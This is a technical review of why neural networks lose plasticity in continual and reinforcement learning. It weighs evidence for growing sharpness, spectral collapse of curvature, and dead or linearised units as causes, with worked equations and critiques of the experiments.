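Training a network tends to raise the curvature of the loss on its next task. Steps that worked on early tasks then overshoot on later ones, or lower the loss on some examples while raising it on others, so learning slows even though every unit in the network still works. Lyle and colleagues made this case in 2023, concluding that the curvature of new tasks at the trained parameters is a crucial factor in plasticity, especially in value learning. They also observed that networks often lose plasticity without having saturated units.

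If growing sharpness causes the loss of trainability, training must sharpen the loss on tasks the network has not yet seen as well as on the current one. This sharpness must also slow learning, rather than merely increase as learning slows.

### Progressive sharpening and the edge of stability

There is good evidence that sharpness rises during training on a single fixed task. Cohen and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of 200 units on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, using full-batch gradient descent and squared-error loss. Their step size of 2/600 was small enough that the sharpness never reached the stability limit of 600. Apart from a brief dip at the start, the sharpness rose until the network classified 99% of the images correctly. In a larger convolutional network, trained with steps so small that they approximate a continuous path, sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of about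 2,228. Cohen and colleagues call this rise progressive sharpening and write that they do not know why it happens.

Part of the answer may lie in the data. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, analysed a linear network with one unit per layer. The bounds they derived on its final sharpness depend on the difficulty of the dataset,

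Q = Σᵢ dᵢ²/σᵢ².

Here σᵢ measures how much the inputs vary along their i-th main direction, and dᵢ is the part of the targets associated with that direction. If the targets depend on directions in which the inputs barely vary, Q is large and the weights must grow to fit the targets. Q also predicted how much fully connected networks with non-linear units sharpened. Random labels are unrelated to the main directions of the images, so their Q should be high. The random-label tasks common in plasticity research may therefore cause unusually strong sharpening.

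Sharpness usually stops rising when it reaches the stability limit, which is 200 at a step size of 0.01. When the sharpness crossed this limit in Cohen and colleagues' network, the parameters began to jump back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little farther at each step. After about 215 steps, the jumps were large enough to make the loss spike. The loss then went on falling unevenly while the sharpness hovered near 200, a regime they call the edge of stability. In another run, they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300, which raised the limit to 300. The sharpness, which the larger step size had been holding down, immediately started rising again until it reached the new limit.

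A smaller step size avoids the instability but slows training. In one comparison with cross-entropy, a step size small enough to stay below the limit throughout took 3,700 steps, while a larger one took 1,000. A very sharp network can therefore fail to train either because the usual step size overshoots or because a safe one makes too little progress in the steps available.

Damian, Nichani and Lee, in *Self-Stabilization*, explain why the jumps do not grow until training breaks down. Think of the loss as a valley. Let x be the distance of the parameters from the valley floor along the sharpest direction, and y the amount by which the sharpness S exceeds 2/η. If we leave out small terms, each step gives

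xₜ₊₁ = −(1 + ηyₜ)xₜ,

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ + η(α − ½βxₜ²).

The number α is the rate at which ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and β is the squared slope of the sharpness itself. When y is positive, x changes sign and grows in size at every step. But at distance x from the floor the loss is about ½Sx² higher, so when x is large, moving to a place with smaller S reduces the loss. Once x² exceeds 2α/β, the sharpness starts to fall. When it drops below 2/η, the jumps shrink, and eventually the sharpness rises again. This theory explains why sharpening stops, but it assumes, as Yoo and colleagues point out, that α is positive, so it does not explain why sharpening starts.

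### What changes with small batches

Most plasticity experiments compute each step from a small random batch of examples, and sharpness then settles at a lower level. Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis (2026), in *SGD at the Edge of Stability*, trace this to batch noise, which keeps feeding the jumps along the sharpest direction. The jumps go on pushing the sharpness down even when it is already below 2/η. The average sharpness they derive is about

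2/η − ηβσ²/(4α),

where σ² is the variance of the batch gradient along the sharpest direction. At a step size of 0.01, their fully connected network settled at a sharpness of about 208 when it trained on the full dataset and 191 with batches of 50. For a convolutional network, the figures were 202 and 131.

With plain stochastic gradient descent, batch sharpness is the quantity that rises to 2/η. It is the average over batches of gᵀHg/‖g‖², with the gradient g and the Hessian H computed on the same batch. Momentum, which adds a decaying sum of past gradients to each step, changes the level again. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* that batch sharpness levels off near 2(1 − μ)/η with small batches and 2(1 + μ)/η with large ones, where μ is the momentum coefficient. If μ is 0.9 and the step size η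 is 0.01, these levels are 20 and 380. Two networks trained at the same step size can therefore start their next task with very different curvature.

Andreyev and colleagues also disturbed networks that had reached their plateau. They restarted training from saved parameters with a slightly larger step size, a smaller batch or, for small batches, more momentum. The loss spiked, and training then settled near a new plateau. A network at its plateau has little room for disturbance, as the sharpness account requires. But these disturbances came from changes to the optimiser's settings rather than new targets, and the networks recovered.

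Not every network sharpens, either. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 with ten optimisers and a wide range of step sizes, from one ten-millionth up. At the smallest step sizes, the sharpness after 200,000 steps was below its initial value. These networks had barely reduced their loss, so sharpening seems to come with substantial learning. Lee and Lee left out optimisers such as Adam that rescale each parameter's step. For those, the relevant measure is sharpness adjusted for the optimiser, and *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026) shows it rising and then hovering in the same way at a constant step size.

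### Why stability on the old task may not carry over

If gradient descent keeps the sharpness near 2/η, a network should start each new task with its sharpness near the limit for stable training at its step size. This is nearly right for squared error with unchanged inputs, because switching tasks then changes only the residual R and leaves the Gauss-Newton matrix as it was.

Even so, a sudden switch can start the network far from the valley floor. Suppose the sharpness is 210 and the step size is 0.01, so that each step multiplies x by −1.1. On a fixed task, x takes about 72 steps to grow in size from 0.001 to 1, which gives the sharpness time to fall. If new targets shift the valley floor by 0.5, x reaches 1 in about 7 steps. Liao and colleagues' theorem assumes that the parameters start close to a path that stays within the limit, which a sudden change of task can violate. Liu and Mou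 measured lower sharpness across tasks when one task blended gradually into the next. Their result is consistent with this explanation but doesn't show which effect came first.

In classification, confident predictions can hide the problem by shrinking the factor C in the Gauss-Newton matrix JᵀCJ. Cohen and colleagues found that the sharpness typically drops late in training for this reason, while the largest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel JJᵀ keeps rising, no longer held back by the 2/η limit. With two classes and one output, C rises from about 0.001 to 0.25 as the probability of the predicted class falls from 0.999 to 0.5. When new labels make the predictions less confident, the same J can therefore produce 250 times as much curvature, and steps that were stable before may be far too large.

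Step-size schedules can have a similar effect. If the step size falls from 0.01 to 0.001 during each task, the limit rises from 200 to 2,000, and the sharpness can rise with it. If the next task starts again at 0.01, it may begin with sharpness ten times the limit for that step size.

One proof that curvature must approach 2/η also depends on having a single loss. For gradient descent with steps d₀, d₁, …, Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, shows that

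Σₖ ‖dₖ‖²(2/η − rₖ) = 2(L_start − L_end),

where rₖ is a weighted average of the curvature along the k-th step. A fixed loss can fall only so far. If the network keeps moving anyway, the average of rₖ, weighted by squared step length, has to approach 2/η. With changing tasks, each switch can raise the loss again, so the total amount of descent has no bound and the average can stay below 2/η indefinitely. The proof therefore gives no reason to expect a network to be at the edge of stability on its thousandth task. It doesn't rule out a sharpness above the limit either.

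The few measurements from reinforcement learning are mixed. Iordan, Deisenroth and Rosca (2023), in *Investigating the Edge of Stability Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on simplified Atari games. When DQN, a standard value-learning method, learned from a fixed set of recorded games, its sharpness rose to the limit and stayed near it. When DQN collected its own data, the sharpness levelled off below the limit, but the loss still became unstable. When C51, a related method that trains with cross-entropy, collected its own data, its sharpness went far above the limit and it was hard to train. With DQN, updating the network that supplies the targets changed the sharpness only briefly, so a change of targets does not always cause a lasting increase in sharpness.

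The objective can also become sharper by itself. *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses agents that draw their actions from a bell curve around a preferred action. Under certain conditions, the expected sharpness grows as 1/σ² as the curve's width σ shrinks, so halving this exploration noise quadruples the expected sharpness. The connection between this sharpening and lost plasticity rests on correlations from earlier work.

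Even if a new task starts with too much curvature, self-stabilisation can act on the new loss too, so excess sharpness is more likely to waste training steps than to stop learning altogether.

### Gradient descent against a random walk

To test whether training on one objective raises the curvature of others, Lyle and colleagues compared two copies of a network that started from the same random weights. One copy trained by stochastic gradient descent on the value-learning version of MNIST, with new targets every 5,000 steps. The other took a step of the same length in a random direction at each update. They then measured the curvature of both copies on random targets.

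The largest Hessian eigenvalue rose in both the copy trained by gradient descent and the copy moved by a random walk, but the outlying eigenvalues grew significantly faster in the trained copy. The gradients of different examples also began to conflict only in the trained copy. Leaving a well-chosen initialisation therefore does not explain the whole change, and the direction of the steps seems to matter.

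However, taking steps of equal length does not mean the two copies moved equally far from the start. Random steps largely cancel out, so 10,000 of them take the weights only about 100 step lengths away, while steps in a consistent direction could take them up to 10,000. The trained copy may be sharper partly because it moved farther. The experiment also lacks a copy trained on fixed targets, so it cannot show that changing the objective makes any difference. It compares the copies' curvature and gradients but does not measure how well they learn new tasks.

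### The test of 128 agents

Lyle and colleagues then examined competing explanations by training 128 DQN agents on classification games with different rewards, images, optimisers and random seeds. For each agent, they compared plasticity with four properties of the network: the size of its weights, the rank of its weight matrices, the rank of its features (the outputs of a hidden layer) and the sparsity of its units. They reasoned that a real cause should correlate with plasticity in the same direction in every setting.

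None of the four measures (weight size, weight rank, feature rank and sparsity) correlated consistently with loss of plasticity. Larger weights were correlated with greater loss of plasticity on CIFAR-10 images, but with slightly less on MNIST images. The correlation with weight rank also changed sign between the two datasets, and the correlations with feature rank and sparsity changed sign with the reward structure. All the correlations were weak.

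Lyle and colleagues' result counts against four other simple explanations, which makes curvature look like the one that remains. But they did not test sharpness the same way, so the result does not show whether it would have passed.

The test may also be too strict. In 2024, Lyle and colleagues argued that weight size can be a cause of lost plasticity even though its correlation with plasticity is inconsistent. Large weights tend to come with a sharper loss, and learning gets harder. But a network whose units have all saturated passes back no gradients, so its weights stop growing. Among networks with working units, those with the largest weights may learn worst. The correlation can reverse if the comparison includes networks that saturated early, because some of the networks that learn worst then have small weights.

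This weakens the 2023 argument, because a rival factor that fails the test may still be a cause. The relationship between sharpness and trainability would probably have changed sign somewhere too, since a network full of dead units is almost perfectly flat and cannot learn.

### Learning curves on new targets

More direct evidence comes from watching networks fit new targets. The loss should fall and then level off too high if a network is stuck in a poor local minimum, but keep falling slowly or unevenly if the surface around it is hard to descend. In 2023, Lyle and colleagues saved copies of a convolutional network at different points of value learning on CIFAR-10 and plotted each copy's loss on a probe task. Early copies quickly reached a low loss. Later copies had shallower and more erratic curves, with no sign of an early plateau. The 2024 follow-up reports that later declines in plasticity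 often took the same form, with shallower curves rather than higher plateaus.

One detail points to overshooting. On some steps, the loss rose on the very batch that the optimiser had used to compute the step. With plain gradient descent, a step changes the loss on its own batch by about

−η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg.

To second order, a gradient step with learning rate η raises the loss on its own batch only if gᵀHg/‖g‖² exceeds 2/η, where g and H are the gradient and Hessian of that batch's loss. The average of this ratio over batches is the batch sharpness. A rise in loss is weaker evidence of high curvature when the optimiser uses momentum, because old gradients can move the parameters in a direction that raises the loss even where the curvature is modest.

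The shallower slope is harder to interpret. At a fixed step size, a larger top eigenvalue makes training erratic but doesn't directly slow progress in the other directions. It could under Adam, because large gradients of alternating sign cancel out in the average direction but raise the running average by which Adam divides each step, making the steps smaller. But the curves would also flatten if curvature vanished in most directions, so the flattening fits either account. The erratic losses favour growing sharpness.

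Network width offers another rough check. Lyle and colleagues found that wider networks lost less plasticity in these games, and Cohen and colleagues found that wider networks sharpen less, which would be expected if sharpening causes the loss of plasticity. However, Yoo and colleagues did not reliably find less sharpening in wider networks trained with squared error, the loss that value learning usually uses.

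### Curvature and scores in Atari games

Results from full Atari games are less encouraging for the sharpness account. Lyle and colleagues computed the Hessian spectra of agents trained on 57 games with double DQN, a refinement of DQN, and saw no obvious correlation between the spectrum and the agent's performance. This is only weak evidence against the account, because they used one run per game and scores depend on exploration as well as trainability. Still, if sharpness were the main obstacle in these games, they might have seen some correlation.

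The gradients were more informative. In Freeway, a game in which agents either reach the maximum score or never improve, gradients on different examples started out nearly parallel. They stayed that way in the runs that failed but became more independent in the runs that made progress. Lyle and colleagues could not tell whether the parallel gradients caused the failures or resulted from them.

### Large target means on a fixed task

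In 2024, Lyle and colleagues traced much of the difficulty in the classification games to a simpler source, the growing size of the network's targets. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that always names the right class earns 1 per step, for a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. A wrong answer followed only by right ones is worth 99. As the agent improves, the targets for its ten outputs drift from 0s and 1s towards 99s and 100s. The network still has to learn a difference of 1, but on top of a large constant.

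To test whether the constant alone reduces trainability, the team removed reinforcement learning and the changing targets, and trained convolutional networks on a fixed regression task with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. The targets were arbitrary values between −1 and 1, as in their probe tasks, plus an offset of 0, 8, 16 or 32. They then trained each network on new arbitrary values, with either the same offset or none. Networks that had larger offsets in the first task reached a higher loss on the second. This happened even when both tasks had the same offset, so the networks were not just slow to unlearn the old mean.

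Large targets alone did not have this effect. In a control experiment, the researchers gave the first task targets with a mean of zero and a smooth component, which they scaled up by different factors. Networks trained on larger targets did as well as those trained on smaller ones on a second task that lacked this component.

These networks encoded the offset in the targets in one direction of their last hidden layer, although the bias of the output unit, a single number, could in principle have stored it. The activations along that direction became very large and nearly constant across images. With a target mean of 100, the largest singular value of the features was around 10⁸, compared with around 10³ for targets with mean zero. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within a layer, reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

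These figures imply very high sharpness. For squared error, the output layer's block of the Gauss-Newton matrix is proportional to the average of aaᵀ, where a is the vector of last-layer features. The block's top eigenvalue grows with the square of the feature matrix's largest singular value, so a rise in that singular value from 10³ to 10⁸ multiplies the eigenvalue by ten billion. The top eigenvalue of the whole Gauss-Newton matrix is at least as large as the block's. The loss of a network that has learned a large offset is therefore extremely sharp in the direction that shifts all the network's outputs together.

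According to the follow-up, sharpness may still transmit the damage, but the targets are the original cause. A single fixed task with a large target mean was enough to produce the damage, so a long series of changing objectives is unnecessary. This result also casts doubt on the random-walk comparison. The trained copy in that experiment was learning values, so its targets were probably drifting upwards, while the random walk had no targets. The outliers may have grown faster because the target mean was rising, and not because of a general tendency of gradient descent.

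Target offsets cannot explain every case, because networks also lose trainability on Continual ImageNet and the random-label tasks, which are classification problems with no growing target mean. In these problems, rising kernel eigenvalues masked by confident predictions could still make the loss too sharp on new tasks, but neither the random-walk comparison nor the offset experiment tests that possibility.

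The offset experiments also show that growing sharpness can easily be mistaken for vanishing curvature. After only a few hundred steps on targets with a large mean, the tangent kernel was close to a diagonal matrix plus a rank-one matrix. A low 99% rank in such a network could just reflect the one dominant eigenvalue.

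## The case that vanishing curvature is the cause

Gradient descent corrects errors slowly if the loss is nearly flat along the directions that would correct them. If training on earlier tasks flattens most directions, a network starts its next task with large errors and few directions in which it can remove them in the steps available. This can happen even when its sharpness is normal, and a smaller step size slows learning further.

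Lewandowski and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023, based on experiments. In a 2026 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Prakash and colleagues added a theory of how flat the loss landscape can become before the network loses trainability, and named the flattening spectral collapse.

### Rank and error on four benchmarks

Lewandowski and colleagues began with a small experiment on 1,280 MNIST images with random labels. Networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU units lost plasticity and eventually did worse than a deep linear network, whose units pass on their input unchanged. The linear network kept learning every task. The researchers inferred that the curvature introduced by non-linear units must be important, but these units also differ from linear ones in other ways, such as being able to saturate.

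They then used the empirical Fisher matrix to estimate the 99% rank of the Hessian at the first step of each task. The benchmarks were random-label MNIST, Permuted MNIST, random-label CIFAR-10 and Continual ImageNet. On random-label MNIST, for example, a network with three hidden layers of 256 units trained with Adam on 51,200 images, for 40,000 updates per task. On all four benchmarks, the rank tended to fall as the error at the end of the task rose. This happened with ReLU, leaky ReLU and tanh units (tanh levels off smoothly at −1 and 1). Leaky ReLU networks kept their plasticity for longer but did not regain the directions of curvature they lost.

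The tanh result is the most persuasive. In the small experiment, tanh networks at first seemed not to lose trainability, but their error eventually rose when Lewandowski and colleagues ran the experiment for more tasks. As the error rose, the Hessian rank fell, while the rank of the network's features stayed constant.

These are still correlations between quantities that drift over a long run, as many others do. The 99% rank is a relative measure, so the results are also compatible with growing sharpness.

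A low rank might do little harm if gradients pointed along the directions that still curve. Lewandowski and colleagues found that gradients did tend to overlap with this shrinking set of directions, though less with leaky ReLU than with ReLU or tanh. In leaky ReLU networks, the average update grew even as the gradient at the start of each task shrank and plasticity declined. They attribute this to the weaker overlap, saying that these updates explore more directions. Adam's rescaling may also contribute, since with it smaller gradients need not produce smaller updates.

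However, a high overlap is weak evidence that a network can learn. With squared error, the gradient is Jᵀr, where r is the vector of errors. Its component along a direction with Gauss-Newton curvature λ is √λ times the error in the matching pattern across examples. Suppose a network has equal errors in two patterns, with eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01. The gradient components are then in the ratio 100 to 1, so 99.99% of the squared gradient lies along the sharper direction. Yet half of the squared error is in the other pattern, which training corrects 10,000 times more slowly.

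### Fast and slow directions

Prakash and colleagues track the errors instead of the gradient. Their theory assumes that the loss is ½‖r‖² and that the Jacobian J stays constant during a task, so each step multiplies the errors r by I − ηJJᵀ. Write the initial errors as a sum over the tangent kernel's perpendicular unit eigenvectors,

r₀ = Σ α_q u_q.

If λ_q is the eigenvalue of u_q, then after K steps

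r_K = Σ (1 − ηλ_q)ᴷ α_q u_q.

Fast eigenvalues are those that the epsilon-rank counts, for which K steps shrink the error to at most a fraction γ of its initial size. They lie at or above the threshold

ε = (1 − γ^(1/K))/η.

The remaining eigenvalues are slow, and the two groups' eigenvectors span the fast and slow subspaces.

With a step size of 0.01, a budget of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.001, γ^(1/K) is about 0.9931 and ε is about 0.69. Training removes 99.9% of the error along a direction with eigenvalue 0.69. Along a direction with eigenvalue 0.069, each step multiplies the error by 0.99931, so training removes only about half of it in 1,000 steps. At 0.0069, a hundredth of the first eigenvalue, it removes about 7%.

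The threshold is roughly proportional to 1/K, so extra steps should help a network that is merely slow. Lewandowski and colleagues tested this on random-label MNIST, varying the number of passes through the data per task from 25 to 400. Sixteen times as many steps should lower the threshold by a factor of roughly 16, though the estimate is only approximate because they used Adam. More passes delayed the loss of plasticity only marginally, although 400 passes did reduce the error at which the networks levelled off.

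The eigenvalues may have fallen by much more than a factor of sixteen, or the longer training on every earlier task may have flattened the loss further and cancelled the benefit. An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the extra steps only to the last task.

### What success requires

Suppose a network succeeds on a task if its final loss is at most v, which means that ‖r_K‖ ≤ √(2v). Let P_F and P_S be the projections onto the fast and slow subspaces. Every slow component keeps more than a fraction γ of its initial size, so

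‖r_K‖ ≥ ‖P_S r_K‖ ≥ γ‖P_S r₀‖.

Success therefore requires γ‖P_S r₀‖ ≤ √(2v). Squaring both sides and dividing by γ²‖r₀‖² gives

‖P_S r₀‖²/‖r₀‖² ≤ 2v/(γ²‖r₀‖²).

The fast and slow shares of the squared error add up to 1, so the condition becomes

‖P_F r₀‖²/‖r₀‖² ≥ 1 − 2v/(γ²‖r₀‖²).

(The inequality printed in Prakash and colleagues' paper has √(2v) in place of 2v, which appears to be a slip.)

How strict this condition is depends on γ. Suppose the initial errors have length 10 and must shrink to length 0.1, so that 2v = 0.01. With γ = 0.001, the right-hand side is 1 − 100 = −99, so the condition rules out nothing. All of the error could lie just below the threshold of 0.69 and still shrink enough. With γ = 0.5, the threshold drops to 0.069 and the right-hand side rises to 0.9996, so training must fail if more than 0.04% of the squared error lies along eigenvalues below 0.069.

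A small γ is more useful for showing that training will succeed. If the initial error lies entirely in the fast subspace, its length after K steps is at most γ‖r₀‖. In this example, γ = 0.001 gives a bound of 0.01, well below the target of 0.1.

This guarantee holds only if the steps do not overshoot. Prakash and colleagues assume that the step size times the largest eigenvalue is at most 1, which is half the stability limit. This assumption excludes growing sharpness, and networks at the edge of stability violate it. The lower bound on the remaining error still holds without it, because the bound involves only the small eigenvalues. But a network with a large fast subspace can still fail because its steps diverge along the sharpest direction.

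A high epsilon-rank doesn't guarantee successful training, even without overshooting. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues, 2026) proves this with a ReLU network whose output weights are all zero. For example, one of 100 inputs could have a target of 1, another a target of −1, and the other 98 a target of 0. The hidden units respond equally strongly to the 98 inputs with target 0 and not at all to the other two. The tangent kernel then has 98 equal non-zero eigenvalues out of 100, so its rank is nearly full. But all the error is on the two inputs that activate no hidden units, so gradient descent never reduces it at any step size. A wide enough network with random hidden weights can remove almost all of this loss in one step.

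Wang and colleagues describe their examples as stylised, and a trained network is unlikely to have all of its error outside the fast subspace. Even so, the example shows that the theory can predict a failure that the measurements miss. The condition on P_F correctly predicts the failure because none of the error lies in the fast subspace, but the epsilon-rank only counts directions, regardless of where the error lies.

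### Spectra before and after collapse

Prakash and colleagues tested their account on networks without the simplifying assumptions. On Permuted MNIST, they trained for 800 tasks with a step size of 0.01, updating the weights after every image. They had found only marginal differences in performance at smaller step sizes, so they chose this one to make the loss of plasticity easier to see. They used 2,000 images to estimate the Hessian's spectrum.

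With ordinary training, the eigenvalue spectrum narrowed as the tasks went on, and it had collapsed completely when the network could no longer learn at all. The two training methods that preserved accuracy also preserved a broad spectrum. A penalty on large weights gave intermediate results, with accuracy slipping by about 1% over the run and a narrower range of eigenvalues than under those two methods. This graded match is better evidence than a contrast between networks that work and networks that have failed completely.

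Training on Continual ImageNet lasted 2,000 tasks. In one example with ordinary training, the spectrum had a broad positive bulk at task 50, but by task 300 most eigenvalues had collapsed towards zero, leaving a few isolated ones. In another example, the collapse happened between tasks 100 and 1,400.

Prakash and colleagues also plotted the share of eigenvalues above a threshold at the start of each task against accuracy at the end. The two rose together on both Permuted MNIST and Continual ImageNet. However, the Continual ImageNet accuracy was measured on test images, so it reflects generalisation as well as trainability.

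The threshold of 0.03 on Continual ImageNet is also far below the value the theory implies. Ordinary training used a step size of 0.0001 with a momentum of 0.9, which is roughly equivalent to a step size of 0.001 without momentum. If each task had 1,200 training images, as in the original benchmark, then 20 passes in batches of 100 make 240 steps. Those steps would remove less than 1% of the error along a direction with eigenvalue 0.03. Removing half of it would take an eigenvalue of about 2.9. The count can therefore include many directions that are slow by the theory's standard, so the correlation does not test the theory's condition.

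Bekal and colleagues found a similar association. They trained networks on thousands of random shuffles of MNIST, with the images shrunk to 7 × 7 pixels, and on a regression problem in which some of the input bits change slowly from task to task. In both cases, the entropy rank of an ordinary network's Hessian fell steadily as its performance declined, while the rank barely dropped in the other models they tested.

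But they computed the Hessian of the final layer only. The outputs are linear in that layer's weights, so its curvature depends only on the features entering the layer and, in classification, on the predicted probabilities. The result is therefore more about the features than the curvature of the whole network. Several of the comparison models also had different architectures and trained on batches of 400 examples, while the ordinary network trained on one example at a time.

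The growing CIFAR-100 sequence is an exception. When Prakash and colleagues plotted all 20 stages together, the relationship between epsilon-rank and performance was much less clear than it was for the first ten stages alone. They give two reasons. Later stages have more classes but the same training budget, so accuracy can fall because the task is harder, which they allowed for by comparing each network with a freshly initialised one. The loss also has low curvature when the network has already mostly fitted the data.

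This explanation is consistent with the theory. If the initial error is small enough, the right-hand side of the success condition is negative, and the network needs no fast directions. Low curvature can then mean that the network has little left to learn, so epsilon-ranks are comparable only between tasks that start with similar errors. Still, the relationship is clear in only half of the stages, which makes it weaker support than the results on the other two benchmarks.

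Prakash and colleagues write that spectral collapse precedes the failure to learn. But they measured the spectrum at the start of each task and accuracy at the end, so this order is partly a result of the design. An earlier change in the network could also have caused both the collapse and the failure. They claim in their title that spectral collapse "drives" loss of plasticity, but they describe the claim as empirical. Their evidence is largely that training penalties that preserve the spectrum also preserve performance, and such penalties change other things in a network too.

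### What might flatten the loss

If vanishing curvature is the cause, something in ordinary training must produce it. Lewandowski and colleagues write that it is unclear what causes networks to lose directions of curvature, and Prakash and colleagues leave the evolution of the spectrum to future work.

The simplified network that Prakash and colleagues analyse suggests one possibility. It has a single hidden layer of 1,000 ReLU units, and only the weights into that layer are trained. The output weights are fixed, and the gates, which determine whether each unit is on or off, depend only on the input and the initial weights. The outputs are therefore linear in the trainable weights, and J never changes for a given set of inputs. This makes the theory exact for squared error, but it also means that earlier training cannot damage the kernel.

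Shuffling the pixels does not damage the kernel either. Prakash and colleagues prove that, in the infinite-width limit, the expected kernel is the same for every shuffle, because shuffling two images in the same way preserves their inner product and the initial weights are drawn from the same distribution for every pixel.

In classification, training can then change only C, the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. Confident predictions shrink C, which explains why only the weighted kernel lost epsilon-rank in this network. For ordinary networks, Prakash and colleagues attribute the collapse partly to accumulating low-rank features. That idea cannot be tested on the simplified network, because its J cannot lose rank.

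Growing weights can shrink C in the same way. *Intrinsic preservation of plasticity in continual quantum learning* (2025) includes a proposition that the trace of a classical network's Fisher matrix goes to zero as the weights grow without limit, because the gradients of the outputs grow only polynomially with the weights while the curvature of the loss falls exponentially. Suppose a two-class classifier has a single output of 2, which means a probability of 0.88 for one class. Multiplying the output weights by 5 raises the output to 10 and reduces the curvature with respect to those weights by a factor of about 2,300.

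The loss can have a steep slope where its curvature vanishes, so the paper's conclusion that unbounded weight growth inevitably destroys plasticity doesn't follow. When a classifier gives the wrong class a probability of 0.999, its output is about 6.9, the curvature is about 0.001 and the slope is 0.999. If each step moves the output by 0.01 times the slope, the network stops favouring the wrong class after about 790 steps. If the curvature were the rate of learning, those steps would remove less than 1% of the error.

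The linear theory goes wrong here because it expands the loss around a point where the gradient is zero. Prakash and colleagues note that an extra term appears at other points, and for a confident mistake that term produces most of the correction. Extreme confidence can still slow learning. With an output of 69, the same correction takes about 7,000 steps. This slowdown happens because the output has to move ten times as far, not because of the vanishing curvature that accompanies it.

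On Continual ImageNet, Dohare and colleagues reset the output weights, which removes any confidence left over from the old task. Prakash and colleagues dropped the reset to make the comparison between methods fair, so some of the collapse they measured may reflect leftover confidence rather than a loss of the network's ability to change its outputs.

Other explanations involve J itself. *SingularClip* (Kastner, De La Vega and Farahmand, 2026) examines the singular values of the weight matrices, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its inputs in different directions. The "spectral collapse" in its subtitle refers to these values, not to the Hessian. In a convolutional network trained on random-label CIFAR-10, the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest grew roughly exponentially in every layer except the last.

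Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the transpose of each weight matrix on its way to earlier layers. Along a direction with a singular value of 0.01, only 1% of the signal gets through. The Gauss-Newton matrix contains this factor twice, so the corresponding curvature in the earlier layers falls to 0.01% of what it would be with a singular value of 1. On a single task, this may do no harm, because the directions with large singular values tend to match the gradients the task produces. A new task can produce gradients in directions where the old task produced little or none.

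Kastner and colleagues isolated the effect of uneven singular values by building them into new networks. They gave each weight matrix a chosen number of singular values equal to 1 and made the rest about 100,000 times smaller, then rescaled every matrix to the same overall size. The fewer large singular values a network had, the more steps it needed to fit a subset of MNIST perfectly. The networks had not been trained on earlier tasks, so the slowdown cannot be a side effect of long training. The experiment shows that uneven singular values can slow learning, but not that ordinary training makes them uneven enough to explain lost trainability.

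Kastner and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the time a two-layer linear network needs to learn a new task. Each layer's weight matrix has a condition number, the ratio of its largest to smallest singular value, and in the worst case the bound grows with the logarithm of the smaller of the two. Raising that number from 100 to 1,000,000 would triple its logarithm. The true slowdown may be larger, but the bound alone does not imply that learning stops.

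Dead units flatten the loss more directly. A dead ReLU unit outputs zero on every input, so small changes to the weights into and out of it don't change the loss. If half the units in each of two neighbouring layers die, only a quarter of the weights between those layers connect two working units. The loss has no curvature along the other three quarters. The Hessian's rank would fall, but the original cause would be the death of the units.

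## The case that saturated and inactive units are the cause

Dead units could explain lost trainability without reference to curvature. A ReLU unit outputs max(0, z), where its pre-activation z is the weighted sum of its inputs plus a bias. The unit is dead if z is negative on every training input, because its output and the slope of the ReLU are then always zero. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by this slope before passing it to the incoming weights, so their gradient is zero. The gradient of each outgoing weight is also zero, because it is the unit's output times the error signal from the next layer. The unit's weights therefore stop changing, however large the loss becomes, and a network in which most units are dead has few weights that can still learn.

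If saturated and inactive units are the cause, a network whose units cannot die should keep learning. This was true of a group of reinforcement-learning agents, but other networks failed to keep learning even though their units always passed some gradient.

### Dead, dormant and linearised units

A dead unit has the same output on all inputs and passes no gradient to its incoming weights. A ReLU can meet this definition exactly, while a tanh unit only comes close, with a slope of about 0.0002 at a pre-activation of z = 5. A dead ReLU can recover if the layers below it are still learning, because its inputs can change until z becomes positive again.

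Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a looser measure. They divide each unit's average absolute output by the average for its layer:

sᵢ = E|hᵢ| / ((1/H) Σₖ E|hₖ|),

where hᵢ is the output of unit i and H is the number of units in the layer. A unit is τ-dormant if sᵢ ≤ τ. With τ = 0, a dormant ReLU outputs zero on every input and is therefore dead. With a larger threshold, the measure can include units that work perfectly well. Suppose 99 units in a layer have an average output of 1 and the hundredth has an average output of 1,000. The layer's average is 10.99, so the 99 ordinary units each score 0.09 and count as dormant at τ = 0.1. Like the 99% rank, this is a relative measure, and one very large value can distort it.

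A linearised unit acts as a linear function on all the inputs it receives. A ReLU becomes linear when its pre-activation is positive on every input, and a smooth unit becomes nearly linear when its pre-activation hardly varies. Lyle and colleagues drew attention to these units in 2024 and called them "zombie units" because they still pass gradients but add nothing that a linear layer could not. They also show that if every unit is linearised in a network with one output and no biases, the rank of the tangent kernel cannot exceed the number of input dimensions. Gradient descent could then correct at most 784 independent patterns of error across 60,000 MNIST images of 784 pixels each.

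In ReLU networks, both problems show up in a unit's firing rate, the fraction of inputs on which z is positive. A unit with a rate of 0% is dead, and one with a rate of 100% is linearised. Robine, Höftmann and Harmeling (2026) track this rate for each unit in *Load Balancing Neurons*.

### Units die when targets change

Sokar and colleagues trained DQN agents on Atari games and found that the share of dormant units, which output zero on every input, rose steadily. To find out why, they trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10. The number of dormant units fell during training when the labels stayed fixed, but rose when the researchers shuffled the labels periodically, jumping at each shuffle. Agents that learned from a fixed set of recorded games also accumulated dormant units, but not when their targets were fixed too. Changing targets therefore seem to matter more than changing inputs.

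Most units that became dormant stayed dormant. Removing them during training did not lower the agents' scores. This shows that the agents were not using these units, but it does not show how well they would have learned if the units had stayed active.

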